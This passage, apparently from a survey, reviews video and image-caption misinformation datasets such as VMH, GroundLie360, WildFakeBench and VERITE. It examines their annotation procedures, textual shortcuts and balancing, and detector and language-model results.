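Negative scores became 0, and the researchers multiplied the results by 100. A rating of 4 therefore earned nothing, and a model that confidently believed every video would average 50. These are the averages for the eight models:

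| Input | False videos | True videos | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim, written out by a person | 66.2 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| On-screen text | 47.8 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| Speech transcript | 41.9 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| Frames | 45.5 | 65.1 | 55.3 |
| Frames and transcript | 48.9 | 62.7 | 55.8 |

The models did best when a person had already identified the claim for them. Without that help, text had no advantage over frames, although it did in FakeSV. This fits the idea that FakeSV's detectors learned something from the wording in that dataset, but the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it. The frames also show much of the on-screen text, so a model could score well on them using only that text.

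The averages combine very different results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.7 with frames, 74.0 with on-screen text and 71.5 with frames and transcript together, so the extra input seems to have lowered its score. With frames alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.0 on true videos and 0 on false ones, so it never leaned towards calling a false video misinformation. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

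A model can also rate a video correctly but give poor reasons. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's reasoning about the false videos with the error that human annotators had identified. When the models had the frames and transcript, they described the error more fully but rated the videos less accurately than when they had only the claim. The video evidently contained useful evidence that a score based on the final answer does not capture, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the models tested.

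The publisher's name also affected the models' judgments. When the researchers attached channel names to videos at random, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL rated a video as more credible if the name came from the set of true videos, whether or not the video itself was true. Detectors trained on FakeSV can learn a similar preference from the labels, but these two models had it without that training.

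## Annotation procedures that make people use the video

FakeSV's annotators had the on-screen text and a debunking article, so they could have labelled many videos by reading alone. Other teams have tried to get annotators to use the footage by asking them to compare a headline with its video or mark where the falsehood is.

### Comparing a headline with its video

*Not all Fake News is Written* (Sung, Boyd-Graber and Hassan, 2023) presents Video Misleading Headline (VMH), a dataset of 2,247 videos that 52 media outlets posted on Facebook between 2014 and 2016. The label records whether the headline represents the video, regardless of whether the headline is true. A true headline can count as "misleading" if the video doesn't support it, so annotators can't choose the label by looking up the claim.

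Three Mechanical Turk workers judge each video. For the headline "Michelle Obama Gave a Speech to College Freshmen", the steps are:

1. Workers decide what kind of headline it is. This one is a factual statement, while others state an opinion, ask a question or only name a topic.
2. Before watching, they rate how true the statement is from their own knowledge, or answer "I don't know".
3. They watch the video.
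4. They rate the statement again, using only what the video tells them. Here it is unclear whether the audience were freshmen, and the answer was "false". The answers "mostly false", "false" and "I don't know" all count as "misleading".
5. Anyone whose answer counts as "misleading" gives a reason. The headline may leave out some of the video's content, imply more than the video shows, or contradict it. The worker then picks a more specific reason or writes one.

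The second step depends on the kind of headline. Workers write down what they expect to see only when the headline is a question or a topic. When it is an opinion, they say whether they know enough to judge it. The majority decides the final label.

The workers' reasons show that some of them used the footage. One objected to the headline "Protesters Gather Outside Chicagos Trump Tower" because the video showed a crowd but neither the location nor the reason for the protest.

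To find careful workers, the team also altered some headlines to contradict the footage, for instance by changing "this woman" to "this man" in a headline about dangerous selfies. Questions like these can catch people who never look at the video. But all the altered headlines were misleading, so a worker who called everything misleading would have got them all right, and workers needed to get only half right to be invited back. Anyone who remembered the 2016 presidential debates could also have spotted one altered headline without watching the video, because it had Trump saying "You're the Puppet" to Biden instead of Clinton.

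### How far the workers agreed

The workers labelled 1,906 headlines representative and 341 (15%) misleading. All three agreed on 75% of the representative headlines but only 47% of the misleading ones.

Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.57 among workers who qualified through the altered headlines. It was 0.68 among those who qualified through MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's trustworthiness from everyone's answers. Like the reliability weighting discussed earlier, MACE tends to give higher scores to workers who agree with others, so higher agreement in that group is expected.

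Agreement on the reasons was much lower, at 0.33 and 0.21. For example, all three workers called "Did This Man Murder A Beautiful Country Music Producer" misleading, but two thought it contradicted the video and one thought it implied more than the video showed. One of those two explained that the video never mentioned her being a country music producer. A reason can confirm that a worker noticed something in the video, but it is a less reliable label than the verdict.

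Workers' political leaning had no significant effect on how often they chose "misleading". The rate was 22.9% for Democrats, 22.6% for Republicans and 33% for independents. This comparison would miss biases that cancel out, such as Democrats being harsher on headlines that favour Trump and Republicans on headlines that favour Clinton. Sung and colleagues also read 50 headlines to look for such biases and found no substantial effect.

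### Whether the first question biases the answer

Asking workers for a judgement before they watch the video could influence the judgement they give afterwards. A worker who has just rated a headline "false" may look for faults in the video or want to stay consistent. A worker who has written down a detailed expectation may call the headline misleading because the video doesn't match it, even if few other readers would have expected the same thing.

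The later question offers some protection, because workers are told to rely only on the video or to assume that its information is correct. There is also a good argument that the expectation belongs in the task, because a misleading headline leads people to expect something the video doesn't contain, and people on Facebook usually see the headline first too. However, they seldom rate it or write down a prediction, so the procedure may make mismatches more noticeable than in ordinary use.

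As a partial check, if workers' ratings before the video predict their ratings afterwards, even among workers who watched the same video, prior belief is probably influencing the result. A better test would have a random half of the workers skip the first question, then compare the two groups' final ratings. The paper reports neither comparison.

### Results for headline, video and both

Sung and colleagues trained detectors built on VideoCLIP and VLM, two models that process video and text together. The results below are F1 scores for detecting misleading headlines, averaged over five random splits of the data.

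| Input | VideoCLIP | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Video | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Headline and video | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Headline, video and transcript | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| All of these and the annotators' reasons | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The video-only VLM detector identified none of the misleading headlines, yet its accuracy was 83%, the highest of any detector that did not receive the reasons. Always answering "representative" would score about 85%, so accuracy here is a poor measure of how well a detector identifies misleading headlines.

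The team considers the low scores for headlines and videos alone a sign that the dataset has no easy shortcuts. They are encouraging, but the detectors with both inputs also did badly. Calling every headline misleading would catch all the misleading ones and be right 15.2% of the time, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 0.152 × 1 / (0.152 + 1) = 0.26

The best detector without the annotators' reasons only equalled this score. A detector that has learned so little from the intended evidence might also miss a shortcut, especially with only about 240 misleading examples to learn from. One possible shortcut is the publisher, since workers judged 29% of website headlines misleading, compared with 13% to 15% of those from newspapers, broadcasters and cable channels. The higher scores in the last row depend on reasons that annotators gave while labelling, which a detector would not have in practice.

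The speech in these videos contains much of what a viewer learns from them. The team used a language model to estimate whether each transcript supported its headline, and the scores differed significantly between representative and misleading headlines. An annotator with a transcript might therefore have labelled some videos without watching them.

### Marking where the falsehood is

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation*, ask annotators to point to the falsehood. Their dataset, GroundLie360, contains 2,044 videos from Snopes, 995 true and 1,049 false, all shorter than five minutes. It has three levels of labels:

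1. whether the post as a whole is true or false
2. which of six kinds of falsehood it contains: a false title, false speech, a misleading edit, computer-generated or altered footage, a title that contradicts the video, or a title that the video does not support
3. where each falsehood is, which may be certain words in the title or transcript, the moment of an edit, or a stretch of video and an area of the frame

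A post can contain several kinds of falsehood, and most of the false ones contain two.

Annotators have to open the video to mark an edit or draw a box around an altered face, but they can find the false words in a title by comparing it with the Snopes article. When they do have to watch, they need to be thorough, because the marked passages usually take up less than half of the video and false speech is often only a short snippet.

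Two annotators worked on each post, and a third settled disagreements about the labels. The team measured agreement on location by dividing the overlap between two markings by the total they cover. If one annotator marks seconds 10 to 20 and the other marks 12 to 22, they share 8 seconds out of 12, which gives 0.67. Average agreement was 0.74 for text, 0.84 for time and 0.98 for boxes.

These figures are high, but exact matches were easier because annotators could mark edits only at the video's start, its end or its scene changes. There is also no figure for how often the two annotators chose the same kinds of falsehood, which is probably the harder judgement. Both also had the Snopes article, so they could agree by following its explanation.

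### When the verdict comes first

According to the detailed account in the supplement to *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation*, software assigns the first label from the Snopes rating, and annotators check for the six kinds of falsehood only in posts already labelled false. The paper's introduction instead describes annotators who first judge the whole post and then each part of it.

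The annotators therefore know that something is wrong before they look. This may help them find a subtle edit, and a Snopes verdict is probably more reliable than an annotator's first impression. But knowing the verdict can also make an ordinary cut look deceptive or a loosely worded title look unsupported. Nobody checked the true posts for the same features, so the data cannot be used to tell how often annotators would have wrongly reported a falsehood in them. Having annotators check a mix of true and false posts with the ratings hidden would provide an estimate.

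*Multimodal Fake News Video Explanation* (2025) has the same limitation. Its annotators had to watch each video and check the title before explaining what was false. They covered all 1,172 fake videos in FakeTT, so their work could also have served as a check on FakeTT's labels, but they did not review the real videos, whose labels are more prone to error.

### What the finer labels reveal about detectors

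Yang and colleagues tested two detectors that they trained on GroundLie360. FakingRecipe, which Bu and colleagues introduced together with FakeTT, reached 76.1% accuracy in deciding whether a post was true or false, and SV-FEND reached 71.5%. The team's own system, FakeMark, scored 62.9%. It prompts general-purpose AI models without training them on the dataset, and it also names the kind of falsehood and tries to locate it. These are its F1 scores for both tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

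| Kind of falsehood | Naming it | Locating it |
|---|---|---|
| False title | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| Generated or altered footage | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Title the video does not support | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| False speech | 29.8 | 12.0 |
| Title that contradicts the video | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| Misleading edit | 10.5 | 2.4 |

FakeMark did best where it could work from the title alone and worst on edits, a difference that its overall accuracy does not show. It recognised only 53% of the false posts and analysed the others no further, which partly explains the lower scores. The scores for location are also hard to compare because some are based on words and others on video frames. The paper gives no results for a detector trained only on titles or transcripts, so it is unclear whether GroundLie360 has the same textual shortcuts as FakeSV.

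Most research on video misinformation can't provide even this much detail. *Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 papers from leading journals and conferences. In these papers, 42 detectors give only a two-way answer, such as real or fake, and 19 of the 27 new datasets have only two-way labels. These 19 include FakeSV and FakeTT, the datasets that other papers in the review reuse most.

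The label "fake" covers very different problems. One of the review's examples pairs a headline about a bomb attack at Brussels airport with footage from a Moscow airport several years earlier. The footage is genuine, so a detector has to identify that it shows the wrong place. A computer-generated video of an explosion in Brussels would have the same label, but a detector could recognise it from flaws in the picture. If most fakes in a test are generated, a detector that only looks for such flaws will score well, and its designers may conclude that it can also recognise real footage taken from another event.

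In a dataset that labels different kinds of deception, one detector separated generated posts from true ones with a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the deception was a changed name, its AUC was 0.5, the same as guessing. Braun and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise generated material instead of misinformation. This matters because generated video is not necessarily misleading.

The review also compared what researchers say their detectors are for with how they test them. In 21 papers, it found a complete argument from a kind of deception to a method of detecting it. Fifteen of these tested the method only on datasets that do not label the kind of deception. None of the 51 papers listed coarse labels among its limitations. The exact counts are open to dispute, because one researcher did the final classification and based it on what each paper states explicitly, but the reliance on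 two-way labels is much harder to dispute.

Five of the 11 kinds of deception in the review, including staged footage and one-sided selection of facts, have no labels in any of the datasets. Even where finer labels exist, an annotator can choose one from the text alone, just as with "real" or "fake".

### Ten types in WildFakeBench

*From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed procedure on a larger scale. Its dataset, WildFakeBench, has 10,107 short videos from six platforms, including 4,122 that are misinformation. Annotators consider in turn whether a video is AI-generated, whether someone has tampered with its text, footage or sound, whether it relies on faulty logic, exaggeration or offensive content, and whether it misuses real material or invents an event. These stages lead to ten types.

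At least three of WildFakeBench's 12 annotators judged each video, and the final labels are unanimous. The team excluded about 1.3% of the videos, which it could not categorise confidently. In VMH, annotators disagreed on 29% of the headlines. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the WildFakeBench annotators may have settled many disagreements through discussion. The paper does not report how often they agreed before any discussion.

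Some of the types also have little to do with truth. An insulting video can be accurate, so treating offensive content as misinformation could train a detector to classify videos by tone.

Detection rates again differed widely by type of video. GPT-4o correctly flagged 94.5% of AI-generated videos but only 16.2% of those with altered footage. FakeAgent, the team's own system, flagged 93.2% and 45.8%. Every video in these groups is misinformation, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%, and these rates mean little without the model's accuracy on real videos. On real and misinformation videos together, FakeAgent was right 68.0% of the time.

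Removing the text lowered FakeAgent's accuracy to 61.3%, removing the video to 61.2% and removing the sound to 59.6%. Text mattered no more than the other inputs, unlike in FakeSV. But always answering "real" would score about 59% if the test had the same mix as the whole dataset, so FakeAgent needed all three inputs to do clearly better than that. FakeAgent also works by prompting a language model, so these results are limited evidence about shortcuts. A text-only detector trained on WildFakeBench might still learn wording that gives away the labels.

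### Time, size and the missing comparison

None of the three papers reports how long the labelling took. VMH's videos last two minutes on average, so three people watching all 2,247 to the end would need about 225 hours in total, not counting the questions, the reasons or the trial sessions. At the team's pay of more than $10 an hour, the viewing alone would cost at least $2,250.

This comes to six minutes of viewing per video, compared with 26 seconds of total annotation time in FakeTT. Longer videos explain part of the difference, but FakeTT's annotators also saved time by working from debunked stories. VMH's workers had to find the misleading headlines among ordinary ones, which took about 40 minutes of viewing for each one they found.

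GroundLie360 avoids that search by starting with Snopes ratings, and annotators had to examine only its 1,049 false posts in detail. WildFakeBench is about five times the size of either dataset, which suggests that a dataset can be large and still have detailed labels. However, 2,393 of its videos came from an existing dataset, and without labelling times it is hard to tell how much attention annotators gave each video.

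None of the teams reports measuring how its procedure compares with a simpler one on the same videos. Sung and colleagues came closest, with a pilot that asked workers a single question about how well the headline represented the video. They dropped the question because people understood "represents" in different ways, but they give no figures for agreement or accuracy in the pilot, so the benefit of the longer procedure is unknown. They could have measured it by randomly assigning workers to two groups, giving both groups the same videos, and asking one a clearer single question and the other the full set. They could then have compared each group's answers with careful judgements by people who had studied each video.

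## VERITE: a test set in which each caption and image appears twice

Besides improving annotation, dataset makers can design the test so that neither the caption nor the image is enough on its own. After their audit of VMU-Twitter and COSMOS, Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE, a set of 1,000 image-caption pairs in which the same caption can be true with one image and misleading with another. They trained detectors on other data and used VERITE only for testing.

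Each pair is labelled true, miscaptioned or out-of-context. In a miscaptioned pair, the caption misstates what the image shows or where it came from. An out-of-context pair joins a true caption to the wrong image.

### From one fact-check to three pairs

The team started with 260 fact-checks from Snopes and 78 from Reuters, all about images that had circulated with a misleading description. It left out articles classed as false claims, legends, satire, scams or misattributions. Articles about videos qualified only if a screenshot clearly captured the claim. Digital art and AI-generated pictures qualified only if their makers had not meant to mislead and the claim misrepresented the picture.

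One Reuters article concerned a photograph of a railway bridge that had collapsed into water. The false claim placed the event in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. In fact, it happened in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. The team took four steps with each article:

1. They copied the photograph, the false claim and the fact-checkers' correct account.
2. They checked that the false claim misrepresented something about the photograph. The bridge claim passed because it gives the wrong date and context. A claim about dead people voting, with a picture on the same theme, would fail as asymmetric misinformation.
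3. They edited both captions. They removed giveaway words such as "supposedly", "allegedly" and "however", and phrases such as "this is not the case". They reworded the false caption to follow the grammar of the true one, and made both begin with a phrase such as "An image shows" or "Photograph showing".
4. They searched Google Images with keywords from the true caption, in this case "collapsed railway bridge", and picked a similar but wrong photograph. It showed a collapsed railway bridge in Chile.

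The article then gave three pairs:

| Photograph | Caption places the collapse in | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Murmansk bridge | Murmansk, June 2020 | True |
| Murmansk bridge | The war in 2022 | Miscaptioned |
| Chilean bridge | Murmansk, June 2020 | Out-of-context |

The 338 articles gave 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned pairs and 324 out-of-context pairs, so 14 true captions have no out-of-context partner.

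### What the balancing guarantees

Papadopoulos and colleagues call this arrangement modality balancing. Only the original photographs and the true captions appear twice. The false caption about the war appears once, in a miscaptioned pair, and the Chilean photograph appears once, in an out-of-context pair.

This limits what a detector can do with one modality. Of the 338 true captions, 324 appear in both a true pair and an out-of-context pair. A text-only detector has to give both copies the same answer, so it gets at most one of them right. It can also get the 14 unpaired true captions right, along with all 338 false captions if it recognises every one. An image-only detector can get one of the two copies of each original photograph right, plus all 324 substitutes:

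text-only maximum = (324 + 14 + 338) / 1,000 = 67.6%

image-only maximum = (338 + 324) / 1,000 = 66.2%

A detector that always answers "true" scores 33.8%. Even with balancing, a text-only detector could therefore gain up to 33.8 points by telling false captions from true ones, which the rewriting in the third step has to prevent. An image-only detector could gain in a similar way by telling the substitute photographs from the originals, since the substitutes came from a Google search and the originals from fact-checks.

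FEVER's symmetric test set goes further and limits a claim-only classifier to exactly 50% accuracy. To match this in the bridge example, the team would have needed a genuine photograph of a railway bridge that collapsed during the war in 2022. The war caption and the Murmansk caption would then each be true of one photograph and false of the other, so every caption and photograph would appear once in a true pair and once in a misleading one. For many false claims, no such photograph can exist because the event never happened.

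### One modality against two

The team used the same kinds of detector as in its audit. It trained them on eight combinations of artificial datasets, then tested them on VERITE with all three labels.

| Input | Lowest score | Highest score | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 33.1% | 43.7% | 67.6% |
| Image only | 33.2% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| Both, joined | 40.1% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Both, with attention | 47.7% | 52.1% | 100% |

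The attention version beat the text-only detector by 8 to 15 points with every training set. On COSMOS, the text-only detector had often scored higher. VERITE therefore works as intended, in that a detector has to use both inputs to get the best score.

The text-only results also show that some clues remain. Text-only detectors trained on the two sets without human-written false captions scored 33.1% and 33.6%, no better than always giving the same answer. Those trained on the six sets that included Reddit captions, from CHASMA or CHASMA-D, scored between 37.3% and 43.7%. Something that detectors learn from Reddit captions must therefore apply to VERITE's false captions too, even after the rewriting. It could be leftover wording, or that false claims are often less plausible, which would be a legitimate reason to doubt them.

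None of these detectors had trained on VERITE's captions, so they could not have learned a clue found only there. A stricter check would train a text-only detector on some of the captions and test it on the rest, much as Brown and colleagues did with questions about videos. All pairs from the same article would have to be on the same side of the split, or the detector could be tested on captions it had memorized in training.

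Even the best detector did poorly. It correctly labelled 70.7% of true pairs, 52.2% of out-of-context pairs and 33.4% of miscaptioned pairs.

### Taking half of the balance away

To find out how much the balancing matters, Papadopoulos and colleagues split VERITE into two tests. One contains the true and miscaptioned pairs, the other the true and out-of-context pairs. Each test keeps half of the balancing, although they describe the split as removing it. In the test with miscaptioned pairs, every photograph still appears once with each label, so an image-only detector can score only 50%. But each caption appears just once, so a text-only detector could in principle score 100%.

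These are the results for true and miscaptioned pairs:

| Training data | Text only | Both, joined | Both, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASMA-D | 64.8% | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| R-NESt | 59.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| Fakeddit | 58.7% | 55.9% | 53.6% |
| NC-t2t | 50.0% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| R-NESt, CHASMA-D and NC-t2t | 58.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% |

A text-only detector trained on CHASMA-D scored highest, at 64.8%. The attention version reached 58.4%, or about 43 fewer correct pairs out of 676. This is the clearest sign that true and false captions could still be partly distinguished by their text after rewriting. The rewriting probably helped, since the same text-only detector had scored 72.6% on COSMOS, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

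The bias again depends on the training data. When the team trained on three combined datasets, including one with mismatched photographs, both detectors that used images beat the text-only one.

On true and out-of-context pairs, the captions are still balanced. A text-only detector that gives identical captions the same label can score only between 48.9% and 51.1%, depending on how it labels the 14 unpaired captions. Four of the five reported scores fall in that range. The fifth, 46.5%, is too low, so either some captions differ slightly between their two copies or the reported score is wrong.

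Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against using the two-label version, especially for miscaptioned images, but much of the later work on VERITE uses it.

### Matching pictures to captions without checking facts

Balancing limits detectors that use only the image or only the caption, but a detector that uses both can still take a shortcut. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) showed how well a detector can perform by measuring whether the image and caption are about similar things.

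Using cosine similarity, they compared the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for pictures and texts:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

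The team's detector, MUSE, also used web search results collected by earlier researchers, who had searched for images using the caption and for text using the image. MUSE kept the closest result of each kind and calculated the similarity of every pair among the image, the caption, the retrieved image and the retrieved text. It passed only those six similarity scores to a small classifier.

The classifier was trained on NewsCLIPpings, whose misleading items pair true news captions with photographs from other stories. The VERITE results cover only true and out-of-context pairs.

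| Similarities used | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| Image and retrieved image | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Caption and retrieved text | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| All six | 90.0% | 80.5% |

A classifier given only the similarity between the image and caption scored 70.9% on VERITE. With all six similarities, MUSE did about as well as much more complex detectors on NewsCLIPpings and better than the best earlier detector on VERITE. A version with a different simple classifier still performed well after training on only 710 examples, so the pattern must be easy to learn.

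On NewsCLIPpings, the web search makes the pattern stronger. The true pairs came from four large news outlets whose articles are easy to find, so a search for a true pair often returns the original article or a very similar one, and the similarities are high. A search with a mismatched photograph returns text about another story. MUSE can detect this difference in similarity without working out what either text claims.

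MUSE scored 51.2% at telling true pairs from miscaptioned ones, barely better than guessing. It correctly classified 89.9% of the true pairs and 70.8% of the out-of-context pairs, but only 12.4% of the miscaptioned ones. AITR, a larger detector that receives the images and texts as well as the same six numbers, scored 51.8% on the same test and correctly classified 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs.

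The bridge example helps to explain why. Both captions describe a collapsed railway bridge, and the photograph shows one. One caption is false because it gives the wrong date and war, but such details hardly affect CLIP's similarity scores. Across VERITE, the median similarity between image and caption is 0.31 for true pairs, 0.29 for miscaptioned ones and 0.24 for out-of-context ones. A cut-off at 0.27 would accept most true pairs but also most miscaptioned ones.

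Similarity is arguably not entirely a shortcut. If a caption names a bridge and the photograph shows a football match, the mismatch is good evidence that they don't belong together. The researchers' case is strongest when the picture matches the caption but the facts are wrong. People who spread misleading captions choose pictures that suit the captions, so high similarity shows only that the two match.

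Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend that researchers stop relying only on artificial mismatches, add miscaptioned images to the task, and test whether detectors can find factual errors.

### Scores since 2024

A follow-up paper, *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), trained detectors on false captions written by an AI model that could see the photographs. Its detector, LAMAR, is trained to reconstruct the numbers CLIP uses to represent the true caption, given the image and a caption that may be false. A large difference between the reconstruction and the given caption suggests that the caption is false.

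*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4o to plan an investigation, search the web for text and images, trace the photograph with a reverse image search, estimate where it was taken and then give a verdict. It excludes the main fact-checking sites from its searches. In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) breaks a post into separate claims and trains one part of the system to judge whether they are true and another to judge whether there is enough evidence to decide.

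The table gives their accuracy alongside AITR's. In the "true or misleading" test, miscaptioned and out-of-context pairs share one label.

| System | Uses web evidence | True or out-of-context | True or miscaptioned | True or misleading | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed answer | No | 51.1% | 50.0% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| AITR | Yes | 81.0% | 51.8% | 58.0% | – |
| LAMAR | No | 76.3% | 66.0% | – | 54.2% |
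| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | No | 74.1% | 76.5% | 80.0% | – |
| DEFAME | Yes | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% | – |
| SAFE-MR | Yes | – | – | 77.4% | – |

LAMAR scores 54.2% on the original three-label test, only 2.1 points above the best result from 2023. On true and miscaptioned pairs, it scores 66.0%, which is 1.2 points, or about eight pairs, above the text-only detector's earlier score, so some of LAMAR's success could come from the wording. The team chose its training captions partly by how well other detectors did on VERITE after training on them, which may have raised LAMAR's score slightly.

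The "true or misleading" figures are much higher, but always answering "misleading" would score 66.2%. AITR's 58.0%, which Braun and colleagues calculated from its results for each label, is below that. When Ni reran AITR, it scored 70.3%, so its result seems to depend heavily on how researchers train or set it up.

Because of the balancing, a detector that uses only the caption can still score at most 67.6%, and one that uses only the image at most 66.2%, when the two kinds of misleading pair share a label. These limits hold no matter what the detector knows about the world. GPT-4o, DEFAME and SAFE-MR all scored well above them, so they must have used both the caption and the photograph.

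Unlike the similarity detectors MUSE and AITR, which could hardly recognise a miscaptioned image, DEFAME did better on miscaptioned pairs than on out-of-context ones. Tracing the photograph seems to have been particularly important. Without reverse image search, DEFAME's accuracy on true and misleading pairs fell from 83.9% to 73.7%, while removing text search lowered it only to 81.8%. A human fact-checker would also settle the bridge claim by finding where the photograph first appeared.

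Braun and colleagues found that DEFAME sometimes accepts a claim as soon as it finds any image that matches the words, even if it is not the image in the post. SAFE-MR is designed to avoid such early decisions. On 600 posts, a third of them from VERITE, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 64.3% when Ni removed all outside evidence. SAFE-MR evidently depends on what its searches find, though the fall doesn't show that it weighs the evidence correctly.

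### Memory, wrong labels and sample size

GPT-4o's score without search may partly come from memory. VERITE's fact-checks date from January 2001 to January 2023, and GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023. Braun and colleagues think it very likely that the model had seen many of the claims with their verdicts. Newer models could have seen them too.

To test this, they collected 300 claims whose fact-checks appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o scored 35.2% without search, and DEFAME scored 69.7%. The new test has four labels and includes claims without images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on VERITE. But always answering "refuted" would have scored 43%, so GPT-4o did poorly on claims whose fact-checks could not have been in its training data.

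Memory should help most with miscaptioned pairs, because those claims had circulated and fact-checkers had written about them, whereas the out-of-context pairs were new combinations. GPT-4o scored about two points higher on miscaptioned pairs, but that difference is too small to show how much it remembered. A fresh set of pairs, built in the same way from recent fact-checks, would be a better test. Rothermel and colleagues plan a similar remedy for their own benchmark, adding new claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028.

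Some of VERITE's labels are also wrong. When Braun and colleagues examined DEFAME's apparent mistakes on VERITE and on their new claims, they found several cases in which the system had correctly disagreed with a wrong label. Label errors matter more as scores rise, because they make up a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for a single score is about three percentage points either way, which is larger than LAMAR's improvement over the 2023 result. Comparing two detectors on the same pairs can be more precise, but the pairs are not independent because they come from 338 articles. A larger set would help, though for each new article someone must rewrite two captions and find a convincing wrong photograph.

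### How much VERITE resembles real misinformation

Rewriting the captions makes VERITE harder to solve from text but also less realistic. People who share a misleading photograph seldom begin with "An image shows". They joke, exaggerate and leave out details their followers already know. Papadopoulos and colleagues criticized their own benchmark for this in 2026, describing its contents as self-contained claims from fact-checkers instead of ordinary users' posts.

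The out-of-context pairs are further from real posts because the team found the wrong photographs itself. Nobody is known to have shared these pairs, which make up a third of the test. The true captions come from fact-checkers' corrections. Only the false captions began as claims that people had spread, and the team reworded them. Rothermel and colleagues therefore class VERITE as only partly made up of real claims.

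This would be a serious flaw in a test meant to estimate how many misleading posts a detector would catch on a social network. It matters less for VERITE, whose main purpose is to test whether a detector can relate a caption to a photograph. Laboratory tests often simplify a task to isolate one ability. However, a detector may learn to handle tidy captions and then fail on untidy ones, and testing on VERITE would not reveal this.

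VERITE also deliberately excludes a lot of misinformation. It has no false claims with incidental pictures, which were common in COSMOS, no pictures altered to deceive, and no videos except as screenshots. A high score on VERITE is therefore little indication of how a detector would handle these. The team suggests adding AI-generated content and other modalities later.

For more realistic material, the same researchers turned to the posts with Community Notes described earlier, a dataset they call X-POSE. It contains 2,881 accurate posts and 2,823 misleading ones, all in users' own words. But each pair of text and image appears only once, so the dataset's design doesn't limit how well a detector can score from the wording alone. Making each text and image appear twice, as in VERITE, would require new captions or photographs, which would bring back the artificial pairs the researchers wanted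 to avoid.

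## Datasets that replace the annotator's judgement with a known alteration

Every three test pairs in VERITE required someone to read a fact-check, rewrite two captions and search for a photograph. Training a detector takes many thousands of pairs, which software can produce by altering true items. These labels are constructed, so an annotator's politics, haste or habit of reading only the caption can't affect them.

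Constructed labels are correct only if the original item was true and the change made it false. They also create a new risk that a detector will learn to recognise the change itself, or the software that made it, instead of the falsehood.

### Mismatched photographs, swapped names and borrowed captions

*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) left captions and photographs unedited and changed only how they were paired. It took true pairs from four news outlets and gave each caption a photograph from another story. One method chose the photograph that CLIP rated most similar to the caption, and another chose the photograph whose own caption was most similar. A third looked for the same person in a different setting, and a fourth looked for a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the software chose photographs of a flood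 in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake.

To avoid pairs that were true by accident, the two stories had to be at least 30 days apart. Except in the same-person method, they also couldn't mention any of the same names.

Name swapping keeps the photograph and changes part of the caption. Software replaces a person, place or date with another of the same type.

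CHASMA, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced along with VERITE, replaces the whole caption of a news photograph with a false one that a person wrote. The false captions come from about 400,000 misleading Reddit captions in Fakeddit. For each photograph, the software picks, with equal probability, either the Reddit caption most similar to the true caption or the one most similar to the photograph, using CLIP to measure similarity. In one case, it paired a photograph of a real protest with a joke about a demonstration, originally posted on Reddit with a drawing. The aim is to keep the irony and exaggeration of human writing, which name swaps lack.

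The team trained the same kinds of detector as in its audit on each dataset, then tested them on new items from that dataset:

| Dataset | How the false pairs arise | Text only | Image only | Both, joined | Both, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC-t2t, part of NewsCLIPpings | True caption, photograph from a similar story | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| R-NESt | Names swapped at random within a topic | 82.6% | 52.1% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
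| CLIP-NESt | Names swapped within a topic with the help of CLIP | 65.5% | 54.0% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| CHASMA | Reddit caption, news photograph | 90.1% | 50.0% | 93.0% | 91.3% |

Adding the image raised the best score by 34 points on NC-t2t but by only about 3 on CHASMA. The combined scores were highest on CHASMA even though the image helped least there, so they are a poor measure of how well detectors had learned to check captions against photographs.

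### Why altered words leave traces

In NewsCLIPpings, each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one. Any quirk in its wording is therefore equally common in true and false pairs, so a text-only detector must score 50%. Mismatching guarantees this only if the makers also balance the captions. On CSt, another set of mismatched pairs, a text-only detector scored 57.4%, perhaps because some captions appeared more often in false pairs than in true ones.

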